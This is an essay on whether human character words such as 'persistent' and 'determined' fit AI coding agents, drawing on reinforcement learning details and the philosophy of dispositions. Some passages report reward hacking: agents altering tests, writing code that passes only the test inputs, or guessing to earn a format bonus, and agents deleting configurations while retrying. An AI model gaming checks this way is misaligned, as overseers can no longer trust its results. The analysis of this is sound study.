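# Whether words such as determination and persistence describe real dispositions in AI agents

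## The words, the agents and the question

Developers and AI companies often describe software agents with words for human character, such as "persistent", "determined", "curious" and "optimistic". An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It acts, gets the result and acts again. Calling an agent "determined" could describe what it did on one occasion, a lasting tendency or a state of mind. Speakers seldom say which they mean, and the three claims need quite different evidence.

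*The Most Surprising Trait of AI Coding Agents*, a Canyon Road company blog post online by March 2026, is a strong example of describing AI agents as determined. It is about coding agents, which write and run software. One of them kept reworking a difficult integration problem, switching interfaces and rewriting logic well past the point where most programmers would have given up. The post says, "The behavior wasn't reckless. It was determined." A few paragraphs earlier, it describes an agent coming to its thirty-seventh attempt with "the same optimism as the first".

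None of this is evidence about agents. The cases are second-hand, from Reddit threads and unnamed developers, and Canyon Road sells software for restricting agents while they run, so it has a commercial reason to portray them as unable to stop. But the post is fairly typical of how people talk about agents. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy credits recent models with "long-term coherence and tenacity". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses "persistence" to describe the company's own long-running models.

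Other descriptions of much the same behaviour don't use such words. Willison (2025) suggests thinking of coding agents as "brute force tools" for finding solutions. People don't usually call a program optimistic because it tries every combination of a lock, so choosing one description over the other seems to add or remove a claim. Identifying that claim requires some knowledge of how the systems work.

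### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The model processes text as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The input text is called the prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

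The model keeps nothing between calls, so each one starts from what Willison calls "the same blank slate". It appears to remember a conversation because the surrounding software sends the whole exchange again with each call.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers make such a model. In pre-training, they run it over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, wherever its output is wrong. They then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the developers' algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

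For coding agents, the check is usually a set of tests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward given only when every test passes "a standard recipe", and *SWE-World* (2026) formally defines the reward $r$ as equal to 1 if and only if all required tests pass on the submitted change. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Amazon applied this kind of reward. Its agent works in an isolated container, making tens to hundreds of calls to a single tool that executes shell commands. The tests then run on the state the agent leaves behind, and the run scores 1.0 or 0.0, with no credit for intermediate steps.

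The training algorithm then compares several runs of the same task. In the simplest version, which Chang and colleagues used for a related search agent, run $i$ out of $G$ gets the value

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G),$$

and the weights move towards runs with positive values and away from runs with negative ones. Apply this to a coding task with sixteen runs of which four pass. The mean is 0.25, so each passing run gets +0.75 and each failing run −0.25. A run that ended early with an accurate report of being stuck gets −0.25 too, exactly as much as a run that wrecked the codebase.

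Chang and colleagues also removed from the coding stage every task that the current model never solved, since a task on which all runs fail gives the algorithm nothing to compare. So the agent trained on hardly any tasks where giving up was the best available result. This would be expected to favour runs that carry on after a failed test, but that is an inference, and they did not set out to measure it. The nearest figure they report comes from an earlier stage for general tool use, also with an all-or-nothing reward, where the average run grew from about 14,000 to about 16,500 tokens as scores improved. Longer runs could mean more retrying, or just more careful work. Reinforcement learning also need not favour carrying on. The search agent lost 0.1 whenever it used up its budget without giving an answer, which favours runs that commit to one in time.

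Reinforcement learning favours whatever the check measures, which can differ from what the designers wanted. Getting the reward in a way they did not intend is called reward hacking. A mild case occurred with the same search agent, which earned a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format. It learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so Chang and colleagues removed the bonus.

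*The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues shortcuts in coding, including altering the tests and writing code that works only for the test inputs. In one set-up in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the agent has to write a function that passes a test file it must not modify, but some of the files require two different outputs for the same input. No legitimate function can pass those files, so an agent that carries on until the tests pass can finish only by a hack. An observer who saw only the number of attempts might well call that agent determined.

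The harness is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. It supplies instructions and tools, executes the tool calls, and controls when a run continues or ends. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison gives a short definition: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

### One run, step by step

The following run of the loop is invented, but its task and test output come from *Coding agent fundamentals*, 2026 lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. A user tells the agent that empty searches crash the program and should print no results instead.

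1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, a note on permissions and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of text that asks for a search of the code. The harness executes the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back.
3. The model outputs an edit and then a call to run the tests. The result is "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s". The harness appends that line as well.
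4. From this longer text the model produces a second edit and another test call. All sixteen tests pass.
5. The model outputs a message to the user with no tool call in it, and the run is over.

Little has to happen for the run to stop, as it does in the last step. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex repeats its loop until the model outputs a message with no tool call. The message may answer the request or ask a question, and either way control returns to the user. If the tests had failed again at step 4, the run could have continued to a third attempt or a fortieth, or ended because the harness limited the number of calls or somebody interrupted it. Willison (2025) writes that a run usually ends when the agent reaches "a loosely defined 'done' state" or gets stuck.

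At the thirty-seventh attempt, the model's weights are the same as at the first, since a run does not change them. The earlier failures are present only as text in the prompt. If the conversation has outgrown the context window, they may be present only in compressed form, because harnesses such as Codex replace a long history with a shorter stand-in. So nothing builds up in the model from attempt to attempt the way tiredness builds up in a programmer. This lack of tiredness is a poor reason to speak of optimism, which involves expecting things to go well. The thirty-seventh prompt also contains a record of thirty-six failures, which could easily make the model more likely to write that it is giving up, though that would have to be measured.

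Statelessness also undercuts one of Canyon Road's own examples, about a team that met the same bug several times, months apart, with people and agents analysing it afresh on each occasion. Canyon Road counts this as persistence. But a new run that carries over no notes from the old one has nothing to give up on, and forgetting accounts for the story just as well. (The humans on the team did the same thing, which is awkward for the idea of a trait peculiar to agents.)

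The harness matters more than the phrase "the agent" suggests. The Texas slides report a comparison by the software company LangChain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. When LangChain rebuilt the harness but kept the same model, the score rose from 52.8 to 66.5. With the original harness, the agent would write a solution, reread its code, find that it looked fine and stop. The new harness kept it working until it had run a check, and guarded against pointless repetition by detecting loops of repeated commands. If one of these two agents is persistent and the other is not, the word can't describe the model alone.

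### Three readings of "the agent is persistent"

Suppose a developer has logs of twenty runs in which a test failed. In eighteen of them, the agent tried at least five more times, so she concludes that it is persistent. She will next give it a task whose tests contradict each other. What basis does she have for predicting how it will behave?

On the most modest reading, her statement is a behaviour record, a description of only what the agent did in those runs. She can check it against the logs. Because it covers only those runs, later runs can't make it false, but it doesn't predict them either. Even an exact repetition of a logged run could turn out differently, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems sometimes produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs. She may still expect eighteen in twenty again, but she is then assuming that something about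 the system keeps the rate steady, which goes beyond the record.

She has assumed a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition even when those conditions are absent. In this sense, "persistent" supports a forecast that the agent will probably make another attempt if a test fails and it still has budget left. The forecast covers future runs, and she can test it by changing one condition at a time. It applies only to the system that has the disposition, so it may not hold under a new harness, as the LangChain comparison suggests. It also doesn't specify what the further attempts will be, so it fits both five small variations on one edit and four edits followed by a rewrite of the tests.

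"Determined" can also be read more strongly, as attributing a mental state to the agent. We call a person determined when she has settled on a goal, sees that it is difficult and keeps to it anyway. If that were literally true of the agent, the developer could also expect it to look for another method when one fails, and to keep the same goal when she rewords the task. A good reason to drop the goal might persuade it to stop even if failure alone had not. "Optimistic" would add that the agent expects to succeed, which should show in what it predicts for its next attempt as well as in whether it makes one. Theories of belief and desire differ on how much of this requires anything beyond a rich enough set of dispositions.

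Even if "determined" describes a mental state in an agent, the word doesn't tell a user what the agent is determined to do, which is what she most needs to know before giving it a coding task. If the tests are inconsistent, an agent determined to write a correct function can be expected to report the problem, while one determined to make the tests pass can be expected to produce a hack. But the hack alone would not show determination of either kind, because training that rewards passing all the tests could make such outputs likely whether or not the system has anything that deserves to be called a goal.

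Canyon Road moves between all of these readings without saying when it does. It reports behaviour, at second hand, when it says that agents went on attempting fixes long after a human would have stopped. It makes a very general claim about a disposition when it says that they need explicit boundaries in order to stop. "Determined" and "optimism" are claims about minds, as is the remark that an agent's intent stays constructive even when the outcome is not. The behaviour described can't separate "reckless" from "determined", because the post lists deleted configurations and overwritten logic among the results of determination, and a reckless agent would leave the same damage. In a person, we would tell the two apart by asking what she knew of the risk and what she was aiming at. Canyon Road gives no evidence on either point, so the word "determined" mostly serves to excuse the agents.

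### Whether the word is true, and what it does to people

That excusing function is a fact about readers. It raises the question of how the word changes what people do with an agent, which is separate from whether the word is true of the agent. A developer who thinks of her agent as determined may leave it unsupervised overnight, trusting it to finish. Another developer may set a hard limit on its calls, because she expects a determined agent not to stop by itself. Canyon Road, which sells such limits, draws the second conclusion. Both developers could be working with the same agent, and a complete theory of its internal states would not tell us which reaction is more common or which word would have led to better supervision.

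*Coding agent fundamentals* separates the two issues on one slide, which tells students that the model has no feelings but that raging at it still degrades their own judgement. Its support for the second claim comes entirely from research on people. In a 2002 experiment with 600 students, those who hit a punchbag while thinking about someone who had harshly criticised their essay ended up angrier than those who sat quietly, by a modest 0.31 standard deviations. The experiment involved no AI and tested venting, not vocabulary. Whatever relevance it has to people using coding agents does not depend on whether the model has feelings, because the students would be just as angry if it did.

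The effect a description has on readers also doesn't show whether it is true. If developers who read the word "determined" were shown to check an agent's work less often, that would be a reason to avoid the word in product documentation, but it wouldn't be evidence that the word is false. A false description can also be useful. "It never gives up" is untrue of any agent whose runs sometimes end in failure, yet it may prompt a developer to put a limit on the loop.

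## What a disposition is and how it differs from a record of behaviour

The developer with twenty logs can use the word "persistent" to forecast an agent's behaviour only if the word covers runs that have not happened, and perhaps some that never will. Philosophers have studied words of this kind for most of a century, mainly using glasses, poisons and electric wires as examples.

Fragility is the usual first example of a disposition. A glass at the back of a cupboard is fragile even though nothing is happening to it. In *The metaphysics of dispositions*, McKitrick calls fragility the disposition, shattering its manifestation, and striking the circumstances of manifestation. She adds that a glass can remain fragile without ever shattering. The striking is also called the trigger, and the glass, which has the disposition, is called the bearer.

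A claim about a disposition is incomplete until it specifies the bearer, trigger and manifestation, and everyday words usually leave some of this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls words like "fragile" and "soluble" conventional, in contrast to canonical descriptions, which spell out the trigger and the manifestation. Translating a conventional word into a canonical description is difficult because it is unclear, for example, whether a glass shows fragility if it splinters when twisted, or whether a house of cards shows it by collapsing. "Persistent" is at least as vague. One canonical version would be that this model in this harness tends to make another attempt when a test fails and budget remains. Another developer may use the same word for an agent that carries on after its user has said the approach is hopeless, and an agent could easily fit one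 description and not the other.

### Why a record is not enough

Rudolf Carnap tried in the 1920s and 1930s to define disposition words such as "soluble" by observations alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Under his rule, if someone puts an object in water, the object is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. Carnap accepted this, but many philosophers did not, since we call dry sugar lumps soluble. A behaviour record has the same gap. If no logged run contained contradictory tests, the logs don't show whether the agent would carry on or stop when it met some.

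Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treats a disposition as a tendency that also covers untested cases. To call a man a cigarette smoker is to claim that he tends to smoke, whether or not he is smoking now. Ryle called such sentences "inference tickets" because they let us infer one fact from another, such as "he will probably light a cigarette" from "he has just finished dinner". They do not report an extra fact about what is inside the smoker. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), a blog post, treats this notion as the key to his analysis of mental words. On this account, if a developer tells a colleague that an agent is persistent, the colleague may infer "it will try again" from "the test failed", which even a long log of past behaviour would not by itself justify.

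But some tickets are bad, so something must make the good ones reliable. The simplest proposal, which Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all held, is the simple conditional analysis:

> A thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

The "would" makes this a counterfactual, a statement about a situation that may never occur. It closes Carnap's gap, because the dry lump would dissolve if somebody dropped it in water. It also suggests an obvious test for the developer, which is to bring C about and watch. Most philosophers now think the analysis is false, though, for reasons that matter to anyone testing a system with other machinery attached.

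### Finks and masks

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to a machine, the "electro-fink", which makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is then true, yet the wire is dead as long as nothing touches it. If the machine runs in reverse and makes a live wire dead on contact, the conditional is false even though the wire is live until something touches it.

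A fink is a factor that removes a disposition's basis when the trigger arrives, before the disposition can manifest. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives the example of a flammable object that someone douses with water before a flame can ignite it.

Critics of Martin's example argued that if the wire loses its disposition only after the touch, some current should flow first, and that if it loses it at the same instant, the example is too strange to prove anything. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, answered that a disposition often takes time to produce its effect. Electrocution requires a certain current for a certain duration, so a sensitive circuit-breaker that cuts the current partway through is quick enough. Bird (2004) makes the same point about poisons, which must interact with the metabolism before they cause illness.

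Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) produced a different kind of counterexample. If someone packs a fragile glass carefully and strikes the parcel, the glass does not break, but it is as fragile as before. The packing blocks the process that leads from blow to breakage without changing the glass. Johnston called this masking, and Bird called it an antidote. Bird's example, retold in Schrenk's *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (2010), is a uranium pile with boron rods that absorb the radiation before a chain reaction can run away. The practical difference from a fink is that unpacking the glass is enough to restore the old behaviour.

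An object can also mimic a disposition it lacks. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. While he is within earshot, the dish would break if something struck it, but it would be odd to call it fragile.

The simple analysis still has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, but has a disposition to break when struck *without packing*. The simple conditional then gives the right answer for both dispositions. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defences fail, for similar reasons. Even if the proposal is wrong about the meaning of "fragile", it is sound advice for describing an agent, because "tends to end the run after a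 failed test, when no re-prompt follows" is more useful to a colleague than "tends to end the run".

### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the conditional but tied it to something inside the object. The causal basis of a disposition is whatever property of the bearer would join with the trigger to cause the manifestation. For the glass, that would be something about its molecular structure. His analysis comes to this. A thing is disposed at a given time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if:

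1. it has at that time some intrinsic property B, meaning one that does not depend on its surroundings;
2. if s occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r;
3. B is the whole of what the thing itself contributes to causing r.

Under this analysis, the live wire attached to the reversed machine correctly counts as live, because it has the right internal structure and current would flow if it kept that structure on contact. The dead wire counts as dead because it doesn't have that structure yet. Without condition 3, a glass that has half of a basis for breaking, and would acquire the other half on impact, would count as fragile because of the half it already has.

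Schlosser concludes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that the repair handles finks but not masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout and still doesn't break. Lewis had anticipated this difficulty and thought it minor. He suspected that saying antidotes mask a poison's disposition to kill and defining poison as a substance that kills "if ingested without its antidote" were only two "styles of book-keeping".

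The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fits poorly with Lewis's own premises. He holds that two objects with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. An unpacked twin of the packed glass is plainly disposed to break when struck, so by his own principle the packed glass is too, and he can't settle the case by writing the packing into the trigger. That looks like a real inconsistency, and the same problem arises in practice when an AI agent's harness takes the place of the packing.

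### Many triggers, and matters of chance

Fragile things break when someone strikes, twists or shakes them. Ryle thought many dispositions, like fragility, had several triggers and manifestations, and most metaphysicians follow him in calling them multi-track. E. J. Lowe denied that any disposition could be multi-track. Barbara Vetter identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone, so that "fragile" means roughly "can easily break". *Dispositional Pluralism*, McKitrick's later book, also allows for dispositions that manifest without a trigger.

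If persistence is one disposition, it would have to be multi-track, meaning that it has several triggers and a response to each. The triggers might include a failed test, a missing file, a refused permission and a discouraging message from the user. An agent could retry a failed test forty times but give up at the first refused permission. If persisting after one trigger doesn't predict persisting after the others, "persistent" is a loose label for several dispositions, and evidence about one of them is poor evidence about the others.

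An agent may continue after a failed test on Monday and stop after an identical one on Tuesday, so neither "it would continue" nor "it would stop" is quite right. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) propose that a thing is disposed to do M if it would do M in a suitable proportion of all the fully specific situations in which the trigger occurs. It is more disposed to do M than another thing if it would do so in a larger proportion of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody knows how to measure proportions among infinitely many situations, some far more relevant than others. A developer can count over a finite set of test tasks, but the choice of tasks then determines how much weight each kind of situation gets.

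A language model's response to the same prompt can vary by chance, so that it makes another edit in one run and writes a closing message in the next. The natural way to describe such a disposition is to give the probability of each response.

### Thirty-seven attempts

Suppose an agent faces a task on which every attempt fails, and that after each failure it stops with probability $h$. To reach attempt $n$ it has to carry on $n-1$ times, so

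$$P(\text{reaches attempt } n) = (1-h)^{n-1}.$$

With $h = 0.02$, the chance of reaching a thirty-seventh attempt is $0.98^{36}$, or about 48%, and with $h = 0.1$ it is about 2%. A plain script with a fixed cap of 37 attempts always reaches it.

Suppose a log shows that something made 37 failed attempts and then stopped. The chance of exactly that result is $(1-h)^{36}h$, which is 0.97% for $h = 0.02$ and 0.23% for $h = 0.1$. The result is about four times as likely under the lower value, which is only weak evidence for it. A script with a cap of 37 would produce this log with certainty, but nobody had that number in mind before reading the log. If the cap could equally well have been any number from 1 to 100, a script had a 1% chance of stopping there, almost the same as the agent with $h = 0.02$.

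Selective reporting of such logs makes this worse, because people write posts about agents that made thirty-seven attempts but seldom about agents that made four. In a hundred runs of the agent with $h = 0.1$, there is about a 90% chance that at least one reaches the thirty-seventh attempt, and people will hear about that run.

A second run on the same task will usually distinguish the script from the agent with $h = 0.02$. The script stops at 37 again, while the agent has only about a 1% chance of stopping at the same attempt as before. Telling the two agents apart takes more runs, but ten of each would normally be enough, because their runs would last 50 and 10 attempts on average.

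The value of $h$ need not stay fixed during a run either. If $h_k$ is the chance of stopping after the $k$-th failure, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{reaches attempt } n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1}(1-h_k).$$

The script is then the special case in which $h_k$ is 0 for the first thirty-six failures and 1 after the thirty-seventh. So the script has a disposition too, though a very simple one. The interesting question about an agent is what its $h_k$ depends on, and repeating the same run can't answer that.

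The developer has to vary the conditions, preferably one at a time. She could raise the limit from 37 to 100 and see whether the runs get longer. She could compare a task that returns the same error every time with one whose errors keep changing, or add a line to the prompt stating that two of the tests contradict each other. She could also replace the record of thirty failures with a two-line summary. If the agent then became less likely to stop, the full record had probably been raising $h_k$. Of these changes, only the higher limit would affect the script.

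Her original record supports only a very uncertain forecast. In eighteen of twenty runs, the agent made at least five more attempts after a failure. If $h$ is constant, $(1-h)^5 = 0.9$ gives $h \approx 0.021$, and so a 47% chance of a thirty-seventh attempt. But the 95% confidence interval for the 90% rate is about 68% to 99%, which puts the chance of a thirty-seventh attempt anywhere from 6% to 91%. This forecast also covers only tasks of the same sort. She is about to give the agent one with contradictory tests, where its behaviour is harder to predict.

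### Bases and surroundings

Lewis's repair assumes that every disposition has a causal basis, as Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson had argued in 1982. Suppose something knocks an object in a deterministic world, where it is already settled whether the object will break. If it won't break, they argue, it is not fragile. If it will, the breaking must have a sufficient cause, which includes a property of the object. The step from "won't break" to "not fragile" relies on the simple conditional analysis, which masks and finks undermine. Lewis thought this flaw harmless because fragile things mostly do break when struck, and those breakings need causes.

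The main argument that some dispositions are bare, with nothing underlying them, comes from physics. An electron has charge and spin, which look like pure dispositions, and as far as anyone can tell it has no parts whose arrangement could underlie them. Neil Williams replies that something without parts could still have some other underlying property. Physicists learn about particles by bombarding them and observing how they react, so we should expect their descriptions of particles to mention only reactions.

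This dispute matters little for software agents, because nobody thinks that an agent's tendency to retry is a fundamental feature of nature. The tendency depends on weights, prompts and ordinary code. The dispute is still a reason to be wary of using "persistent" as an explanation. Molière mocked a learned man who explained that opium sends people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", which just means its power to cause sleep. Saying that an agent made thirty-seven attempts because it is persistent explains little more, although it does at least imply that the run was not a fluke.

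A more important question is whether the basis of a disposition has to be inside its bearer. Lewis argues that it does, using the example of Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who messes with Willie gets hurt. Although this pattern is perfectly reliable, Lewis doesn't count it as Willie's own disposition. He attributes it to the brother, because the brother's intrinsic properties cause the harm.

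Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. Her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A body weighs less on the Moon without changing in itself. A town becomes less vulnerable when an ally stations troops nearby, even if nothing inside its walls has changed. In a similar example from Sydney Shoemaker, a key loses its disposition to open his front door when he replaces the lock. One can answer that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, and still has it. This answer works well enough for the key but is less convincing for the town, because "vulnerable" seems to describe a thing in its actual surroundings.

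Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) defends the older view that all dispositions are intrinsic. He argues that his definition of an extrinsic disposition is simpler than McKitrick's and that hers conflicts with the accepted definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". He also appeals to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions in a world where nothing else existed. That intuition is strong for fragility, but it is hard to have any intuition about vulnerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with McKitrick.

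### What a re-prompting harness does

Take a model with $h = 0.1$ and put it in a harness that re-prompts it whenever it tries to stop, up to three times in a run. Assume that the model always goes back to work and that its $h$ stays the same. (Whether re-prompts behave so neatly is a matter for experiment.) The run reaches a thirty-seventh attempt as long as the model tries to stop no more than three times in thirty-six opportunities:

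$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{36}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{36-k} \approx 0.51.$$

That is slightly more than the 48% for the model with $h = 0.02$ and no re-prompts. Someone who knew only how often each system got that far could hardly tell them apart, although one model tries to stop five times as often as the other.

Whether the harness masks the first model's disposition to stop depends on what counts as stopping. If stopping means that the run ends, the harness prevents it, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. If stopping means that the model outputs a closing message with no tool call, nothing prevents it, and the log will contain that message followed immediately by the re-prompt. Lewis draws a similar distinction for interrupted processes, where a thing may have a finkish disposition to complete the process and an ordinary disposition to begin it. A developer can therefore learn more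 about the model by counting closing messages than by measuring run lengths.

The harness does not replace the model's disposition, at least when the model alone is the bearer, because a re-prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Replacement would require a fink, such as a harness that switched to a different model as soon as a test failed. A completion instruction that is in the prompt from the start is harder to classify. It resembles packing because it lies outside the model. But if the bearer is the model together with its prompt, the instruction is part of the bearer, and removing it leaves a different bearer with a different basis.

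The model and harness together do acquire a disposition to carry on, even though the model alone is still disposed to stop. Lewis allows for a system to have its own disposition when he describes himself and a yellow disc as a two-part system, disposed to produce a sensation of yellow when its parts come together. Praising the model for the pair's persistence would be like calling Willie dangerous because of his brother. The comparison isn't perfect, since Willie's brother can fight without Willie, while a harness can't edit code without a model. It is therefore better to credit the pair than the harness alone.

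It is less clear whether the *pair* also has a masked disposition to stop. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss the parallel case of people who mean to follow a rule but make mistakes. They argue that such people can't have a plain disposition to follow the rule that their other dispositions mask, because some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the same people. By that reasoning, a product that always ships with a re-prompting harness has no hidden tendency to end its runs early. Lewis is more permissive and thinks one thing can have opposite dispositions at once, provided that one of them is finkish.

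An engineer benefits from knowing that a harness masks an agent's disposition to stop if users can disable re-prompts in the settings, because the agent will then stop. If nobody can ever remove the harness, knowing about the masked disposition doesn't help the engineer predict how the product will behave.

### The thermostat

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold, and it would have done so last night if the night had been colder. Arguably, any pattern that holds across unobserved cases is a disposition in a thin sense, whether in a thermostat or an agent. This doesn't imply that either has a mind.

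The claim is too generous as it stands. Suppose a company gives its agent only easy tasks, and the tests pass within ten attempts in every run. "It never stops before the tests pass" is then true of every run, including the ones nobody has looked at. But we can't infer from this what the agent would do with contradictory tests, because it never faced any. To count as a disposition, the pattern has to extend to cases that never happen. The thermostat meets this stricter standard, because the heating would come on if someone held ice against its sensor in July.

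With that amendment, the thin sense is close to the simple conditional analysis, and anyone who requires an intrinsic basis will raise the same counterexamples again. The dead wire on the electro-fink would conduct, and people who bothered Willie would suffer for it. These patterns hold even in unobserved and unrealised cases, yet the wire is not live and Willie is not dangerous. Similarly, a model that keeps going only because it is re-prompted has the pattern only because of something outside it. The thin sense is also very easy to satisfy. If supporting a conditional were enough, even being triangular would be a disposition, since, as Hugh Mellor observed in 1974, anyone who correctly counted the corners of a triangular thing would get three.

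The reply is that the disposition in each counterexample still exists but belongs to something else. Willie's brother is disposed to hurt people who bother Willie, and the wire and the machine together are disposed to conduct. Likewise, a thermostat on a shop shelf heats nothing, and people who credit one with keeping a house warm are really talking about the thermostat, the wiring and the boiler. If the system includes all of these parts, the basis of the disposition lies inside it, as Lewis requires. McKitrick would not need to widen the system, since on her view the thermostat itself can have the disposition because of its surroundings. Dispositions are easy to come by, and merely having one is no distinction, but "Usually stops after about ten failures, even with budget left" is informative because it gives a trigger and a number.

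If the boundary is widened so that the bearer includes the harness, the prompt and the usual run of tasks, however, changing any of these creates a new bearer, to which the developer's old forecasts no longer apply. The demand for an intrinsic basis is therefore useful even to someone who rejects it as metaphysics. A tendency that comes from the model's weights may survive a move to another company's harness, while one that comes from re-prompts is lost without the software that sends them.

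## What persistence and determination require

Once the developer has decided what to call persistent, such as the model in its usual harness, she still has to specify which tendency she means, because engineers use "persistent" for at least four different things.

An agent may be called persistent because it carries on after a failure, like a download program that requests the same file from an unresponsive server every ten seconds. It may keep its goal while changing its means, like a programmer who stops trying to repair a library and writes a replacement. It may retain information over time, as in "persistent storage" or "persistent login". Or it may have no stopping rule and run until someone shuts it down.

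Only carrying on after failure and keeping a goal through changes of method resemble the human quality. A diary retains information and a tap can drip for days, but we wouldn't call either determined. Retaining information also covers several different properties. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a system can preserve a conversation, a paused task, memories of earlier encounters, learned procedures, the state of its surroundings or its permission to act. They want developers to report these separately, because lasting permissions carry a different risk from lasting memories. A scheduled agent that keeps its credentials can go on modifying a live system after the policy behind the task has changed, even if it has no tendency to continue after failure.

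Still, people rely partly on retained information when they persist. According to *Resisting, Recognizing, and Returning* (Moshontz and Hoyle, 2020), earlier psychologists treated persistence as resisting the urge to give up, but people often pause and resume everyday goals many times. Someone who forgets about her novel for ten years has not persisted with it, even if she never felt like abandoning it. Similarly, an agent whose run has ended can't return to its goal unless a file or the harness has stored the goal.

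### Goals that only a belief can end

The best-known formal account of keeping a goal is much older than language models. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. Their central notion is the persistent goal. For an agent $x$ and a condition $p$,

$$
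\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv{}& \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER } p) \wedge \text{BEL}(x,\neg p) \wedge {}\\
& \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER } p)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

BEL means "believes", and $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. In words, the agent has the goal that $p$ will come true, believes that $p$ isn't true yet, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be.

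The number of attempts doesn't determine whether an agent has a persistent goal. An agent with a fixed 2% chance of stopping after each failure has no persistent goal, however long it runs, because it stops by chance and not because of anything it has come to believe. An agent that quits after two attempts because it has proved that the tests contradict each other may have had a persistent goal.

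Munindar Singh showed in 1992 that an agent can have a persistent goal without ever trying to achieve it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) explains why. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. If an agent has a persistent goal that $p$ and never comes to believe that $p$ is impossible, it must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only after coming to believe that $p$ is true. If the agent is always right when it believes this, $p$ must come about, even if the agent does nothing. To rule out such endless procrastination, the paper adds the assumption that an agent with a persistent goal must eventually adopt a plan that it believes will work, unless it first concludes that the goal is impossible.

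An agent also needs more than a goal to try again. *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 web page on the theory, lists seven properties that the two took from the philosopher Michael Bratman. One is that agents track their attempts and are inclined to try again when they fail. In the version by Creel and colleagues, an agent whose plan has failed keeps the goal as long as it thinks success is possible, but it has no intention in the full sense until it believes in a plan again.

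The new plan may involve the same action. Singh had noticed that under Cohen and Levesque's definitions, an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it can't have the goal of having done what it believes it has just done. Creel and colleagues answer with the example of a lumberjack who repeats his swing but wants a deeper cut each time. The example gives the developer a rough way to tell persistence from mere repetition in a log. Rerunning a test after an edit can produce a new result, but rerunning it with nothing changed usually can't, unless the test is unreliable.

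An agent with a plain persistent goal is "fanatically" committed, in the terms of Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) Cohen and Levesque also define a relativised goal, which the agent has relative to a further condition $q$, typically its reason for having the goal. This adds one more way out, so that the last clause becomes

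$$\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\neg q),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER } p)\big).$$

Someone on her way to buy milk for a friend can turn back when she learns the friend already has some, even though the shop is still open.

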